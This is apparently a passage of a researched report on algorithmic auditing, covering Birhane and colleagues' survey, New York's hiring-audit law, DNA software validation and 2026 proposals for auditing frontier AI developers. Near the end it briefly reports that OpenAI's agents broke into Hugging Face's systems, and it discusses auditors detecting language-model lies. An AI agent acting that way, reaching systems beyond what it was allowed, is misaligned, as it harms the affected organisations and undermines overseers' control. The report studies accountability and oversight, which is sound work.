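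The ranking has weak support. Birhane and colleagues chose ProPublica and The Markup because they were two of the most prominent outlets doing this work, and outlets become prominent partly by having an impact. They did not count how many of the two outlets' investigations led to nothing, or look at a typical newspaper that tried an audit once. For academia, they gathered hundreds of papers, including many that probably had few readers. Two leading newsrooms were very likely to look better than that sample.

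In most of the survey's best-documented outcomes, much of the pressure came from someone other than the auditor who got the credit. In Kun's terms, journalists are good at getting information and can provoke discussion of it, but they have no legal power to impose a sanction.

| Outcome | Auditor credited | Who else played a part |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook stops using an audience tool for housing advertisements | ProPublica and The Markup | US Department of Justice |
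| Facebook pledges to remove discriminatory credit advertisements | The Markup | Nobody named |
| Idaho has to stop cutting disability assistance by formula | ACLU | A federal court |
| The Home Office abandons its visa tool | Foxglove | The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants |
| The UK government drops the A-level algorithm | Foxglove | Protesting students and politicians |
| HireVue stops analysing faces | ORCAA, in part | The Electronic Privacy Information Center |
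| TikTok pays £12.7 million | ICO | Two tribunals, which confirmed the ICO's power |

An audit can be essential without being sufficient, and the Justice Department might never have looked at Facebook's advertising if reporters had not written about it first. But if impact means that a harmful system stops running, the campaigners' record here is at least as strong as the journalists'. Idaho's formula, the visa tool and the A-level algorithm were all dropped, while COMPAS and the liver algorithm seem to have stayed in use after journalists investigated them. The cases are hand-picked and too few to rank either group above the other.

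The journalists' work also had more time to produce results. ProPublica's first story on Facebook's advertising led to a settlement more than five and a half years later. The newest papers in the academic sample date from 2022, and Birhane and colleagues finished much of their reading in the summer of 2023.

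## The recommendations and the evidence from later audit rules

Birhane and colleagues end their paper with eight takeaways, most of them addressed to academics who want their audits to lead to change. The takeaways share the idea that an audit's effect depends less on how well the auditor runs the test than on what they choose to test, whom they work with and what they ask for. The paper has no success rates to compare, so these are well-informed hypotheses rather than findings. Some can now be checked against a city law, a standard for DNA software and the 2026 proposals for auditing the most advanced AI models.

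### The eight takeaways

Birhane and colleagues say that one of the biggest influences on an audit's impact was the auditor's relationship with the people affected, the company and others with a stake in the result. A better way of measuring bias achieves little if the company can ignore the findings. They therefore suggest that policymakers attach heavier consequences to audit results, and publish and review the audits that companies submit.

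"AI Auditing" also recommends that auditors put more work into the stages before and after evaluation. The academic papers it reviewed were mostly about evaluation itself, and few dealt with discovering harms, communicating results or organising people to act on them. Access also matters, because some regulators and law firms can legally demand to see a system, but most other auditors have to test a stand-in, which the company can then say isn't its product.

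Two of the takeaways are in tension. One is to look beyond the model to the people and institutions around it, as ecosystem audits do. The other is that "impact increases with specificity", so an auditor should name the target, the demand and the expected response. The company then knows what to fix, and campaigners know what to ask for. Birhane and colleagues cite ORCAA's audit of HireVue as too general to support any demand. But if an audit is too narrow, the company can fix one product and leave the wider problem alone. They tell auditors to be highly specific without losing the wider view, but they don't explain how. One way would be to audit a single county's child welfare tool and interview the families and social workers who deal with it.

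"AI Auditing" also recommends a wider range of methods and auditors. Computer scientists favour statistics, while many auditors outside academia rely on document review, interviews and investigative reporting. Campaigners tend to be good at publicity but short of technical staff, and academics often have the opposite problem, so the two could help each other.

Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's goal, target, design, scope and communication can matter much more to its impact than its timing or the type of auditor. Early access is of little use to internal auditors if they can't persuade their colleagues, or if the company censors their findings or retaliates. External auditors are free to publish but easy to ignore. The conclusion may be right, but the survey can't establish it, because nearly all of its visible successes came from external auditors, and internal auditors did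 most of their work confidentially.

Finally, Birhane and colleagues accept that audits cannot address some harms, such as the chilling effect of surveillance and the concentration of corporate power. A face recognition system, for example, could be equally accurate for everyone and still frighten people away from a protest. The researchers say that opposing such harms will probably take moral or rights-based arguments.

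The paper's recommendations to policymakers depend on the type of auditor. External auditors need legal protection and access to data. Internal auditors need rules that require them to report outside the company, as well as standards for the products they assess and for their own conduct.

### What auditors told the same team

The companion study by Ojewale and colleagues supports several of these points, although it comes from the same team. They interviewed 35 people at 24 organisations, starting with people they already knew. They also catalogued 390 audit tools and sorted them by the stage of an audit each was for.

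| Stage | Tools |
|---|---|
| Discovering harms | 43 |
| Identifying and managing standards | 184 |
| Access provided by the company | 12 |
| Collecting data from outside | 42 |
| Analysing performance | 116 |
| Communicating results | 2 |
| Advocacy | 13 |

The figures add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve more than one stage, and a table in the study gives slightly higher numbers. The imbalance is clear in both versions, but it is a poor measure of what auditors lack, because they need software to measure bias but not to tell a newspaper about the result.

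The interviews are better evidence. One auditor at a campaign group said, "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data", and added that companies usually let in only people willing to praise the technology. Another thought designing the penalties should matter as much as designing the audit. In the earlier survey by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, more than 65% of practitioners said the audited company had not committed to fixing problems within a set time.

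Several external auditors feared legal action. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data donated by users. The company suggested that a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission required this, but withdrew the claim when the Commission said it was inaccurate. American auditors also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that could make it a crime to collect data in violation of a website's terms of service. One journalist said that an exemption from this law would help more than the access promised under the EU's Digital Services Act, because platforms had always found ways to make official access useless for holding them to account.

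### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test so far of what happens when a government requires audits. Since July 2023, the city has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

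The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each group. For a tool that selects candidates, this is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, and a ratio of at least 0.8 satisfies the four-fifths rule. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). This doesn't prove the rest were breaking the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their tools are covered, and outsiders can't see which tools they use. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

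Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, including audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register. Some employers or auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, and one report became unavailable before the team could verify its data.

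The audits were also weak tests of bias. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors can leave these applicants out of the calculation. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives the women an impact ratio of 0.8. If another 50 women had applied without stating their sex, and the tool had rejected them all, the women's true selection rate would be 40 out of 150 and their impact ratio only 0.53. Gerchick and colleagues found that, after accounting for such missing data, tools could often violate the four-fifths rule. The median test can also miss bias among the highest-scoring applicants. If an employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, men and women could be equally likely to score above the median while nearly everyone interviewed is a man.

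The city's rules leave some of this to the auditors by design. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules don't settle how an auditor should get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

The biggest gap is in the consequences, because the law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer breaks the law by skipping the audit, but a bad result is not a violation. A rejected applicant could still use a bad result in a discrimination case, which gives employers a reason to decide that their tool isn't covered. This might help explain why 96% of the impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8, though the tools might also have produced fairly even results by this measure.

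Enforcement was also poor. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency responsible. The Comptroller called the agency's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its complaint handling and compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt reported in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

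Local Law 144 follows some of Birhane and colleagues' advice by requiring independent auditors and public reporting and by applying to particular tools. Its record supports their view that the stages before and after the test matter. Few employers published anything, and the law did not require them to act on any result, so better calculations would not have helped much.

### DNA software that passed its audits

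In New York, most employers published no audit. A vague standard can make even detailed audits much less useful. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in probabilistic genotyping software, which American crime laboratories use to analyse DNA. They took their definition of an audit from Birhane and colleagues.

The software compares two explanations of a DNA sample, for example that it came from the defendant and two strangers, or from three strangers. Its output is a number for how much better one explanation fits than the other. An analyst first has to estimate how many people contributed to the sample, and a wrong estimate can change the output a lot. Each laboratory must test the software before using it on real cases. A standard called ASB 018 describes how to do this.

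Jin and colleagues examined five test reports, more than 280 pages in all, on STRmix, a widely used program. All five could be read as meeting the standard, but all fell short of its goals. The standard is supposed to cover the analyst as well as the software, but two laboratories gave the program the true number of contributors, which no analyst would know in a real case. In another laboratory's tests, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples. Under the standard, laboratories are also supposed to work out which samples the software can't handle reliably, but none of the reports included such limits.

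Jin and colleagues blame the wording of the standard, which often requires laboratories to "address" or "consider" something, and they can do this with little or no testing. Some of the reports also carry the software developer's copyright, which suggests that the developer did part of the work. If it did, that part may not count as an audit under Birhane and colleagues' definition, which requires the auditor to be separate from the engineers.

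These weaknesses matter because courts rely on the tests. In two federal cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, judges excluded the software's results because the samples were outside the range that the laboratory had validated. In *Anderson*, the court treated compliance with standards, including those of the body behind ASB 018, as a reason to admit the evidence. An audit can therefore protect a defendant by setting clear limits, but it can also help to convict them if it sets none.

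The study is small and deliberately generous about what counts as compliance. Jin and colleagues expect that about 100 such reports exist, but they could find only five in the public repository. Three of the five predate the standard, and only one claims to meet it. Two team members regularly testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software. The study shows what the standard permits but doesn't measure how often laboratories take advantage of it.

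### Who should audit the most advanced models?

By 2026 the argument had moved to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published in January, contains a detailed plan for professional auditors to examine the companies that build them. The auditors would see confidential material such as model internals, training processes and governance records, and interview staff. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

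The plan has four levels of assurance. The first is roughly the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for all frontier AI. The second, for the leading companies, gives auditors more access and relies less on what the company says. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet.

Much of this matches what Birhane and colleagues wanted for internal auditors. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, choose their own measures and wait before moving between auditing and industry. An accreditation scheme would certify them, and a separate body would supervise them and could revoke their accreditation. The plan would also legally protect good-faith outside research. Some of its contributors work at organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could expect more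 work if companies adopted it.

The plan is weaker on what happens to a company that does badly in an audit. None of its eight recommended next steps would require the company to fix a fault or withdraw a model. The two steps meant to encourage adoption concern insurance and government purchasing. Losing a government contract would hurt the company, but it could still sell the same model to everyone else.

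The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, centres its criticism on that omission. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), published in September, CDT warned that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It gave the example of Local Law 144, which it considered too narrow to change what employers do. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the piece and used to lead responsible AI strategy at Meta, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). She and her colleagues also noted that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks and could miss harms to civil rights.

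CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. CDT (2025) explained how assessment against a defined standard can lead to action, such as required repairs or a decision on whether a product may be sold. Local Law 144 defines a measure but sets no pass mark, so its audits can't lead to either.

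There is also disagreement about how to make audits independent. Safety claims currently rest on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). The Federation wants a separate body to provide accreditation and funding. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that OpenAI supports, would instead place outside evaluators inside the companies, where they would see a great deal but might come to depend on the companies.

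### Access and its price

Defenders of professional audits reply that outsiders can't do the same work. Brundage and colleagues point out that most outside assessments rely on public information, which rarely reveals exactly how a company ran a test or whether it left out bad results. Some details must also stay secret for security reasons, and a company will share them only with someone bound to protect them, as financial auditors already are. A journalist who tests a chatbot from outside can't check how well the company guards the model against theft.

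Companies can attach conditions to the access they grant, which weakens this reply. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually grant access through individual contracts and can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers were restricted to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A journalist interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues had warned that inside access "can actually be a trap" because it gives such a limited view.

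How much access an auditor needs also depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of a model each one could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. They tried this on three tasks:

| Task | What helped the auditor most |
|---|---|
| Estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | More queries and a larger auditor |
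| Detecting when a developer passes off the answer to a different input as the real one | Access to the model's internals |
| Detecting lies by a language model | A first look at the internals, after which more access added little |

The first two experiments used small models trained on artificial data, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for frontier systems. Still, they suggest that the two sides are partly talking about different kinds of audit. An external auditor who is allowed many queries may measure discrimination well. To catch a company that manipulates the evidence, an auditor probably needs access to the model's internals, and the company under suspicion has the most reason to refuse it. This is a good argument for a legal right of access that doesn't depend on a contract.

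American rules don't yet go that far. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues say it defines them so narrowly that the Hugging Face break-in didn't count. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says the future auditors would check safety protocols and legal compliance, and compares them to financial accounting firms. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised the White House's accord on AI for a "giant loophole", asking who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from stricter rules on who may provide it.

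Some newer proposals include consequences. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported that California's governor wanted action within 30 days on bills that would require outside oversight of large AI developers and let the state order emergency shutdowns. It was still unclear whether Congress would combine audits with mandatory fixes.
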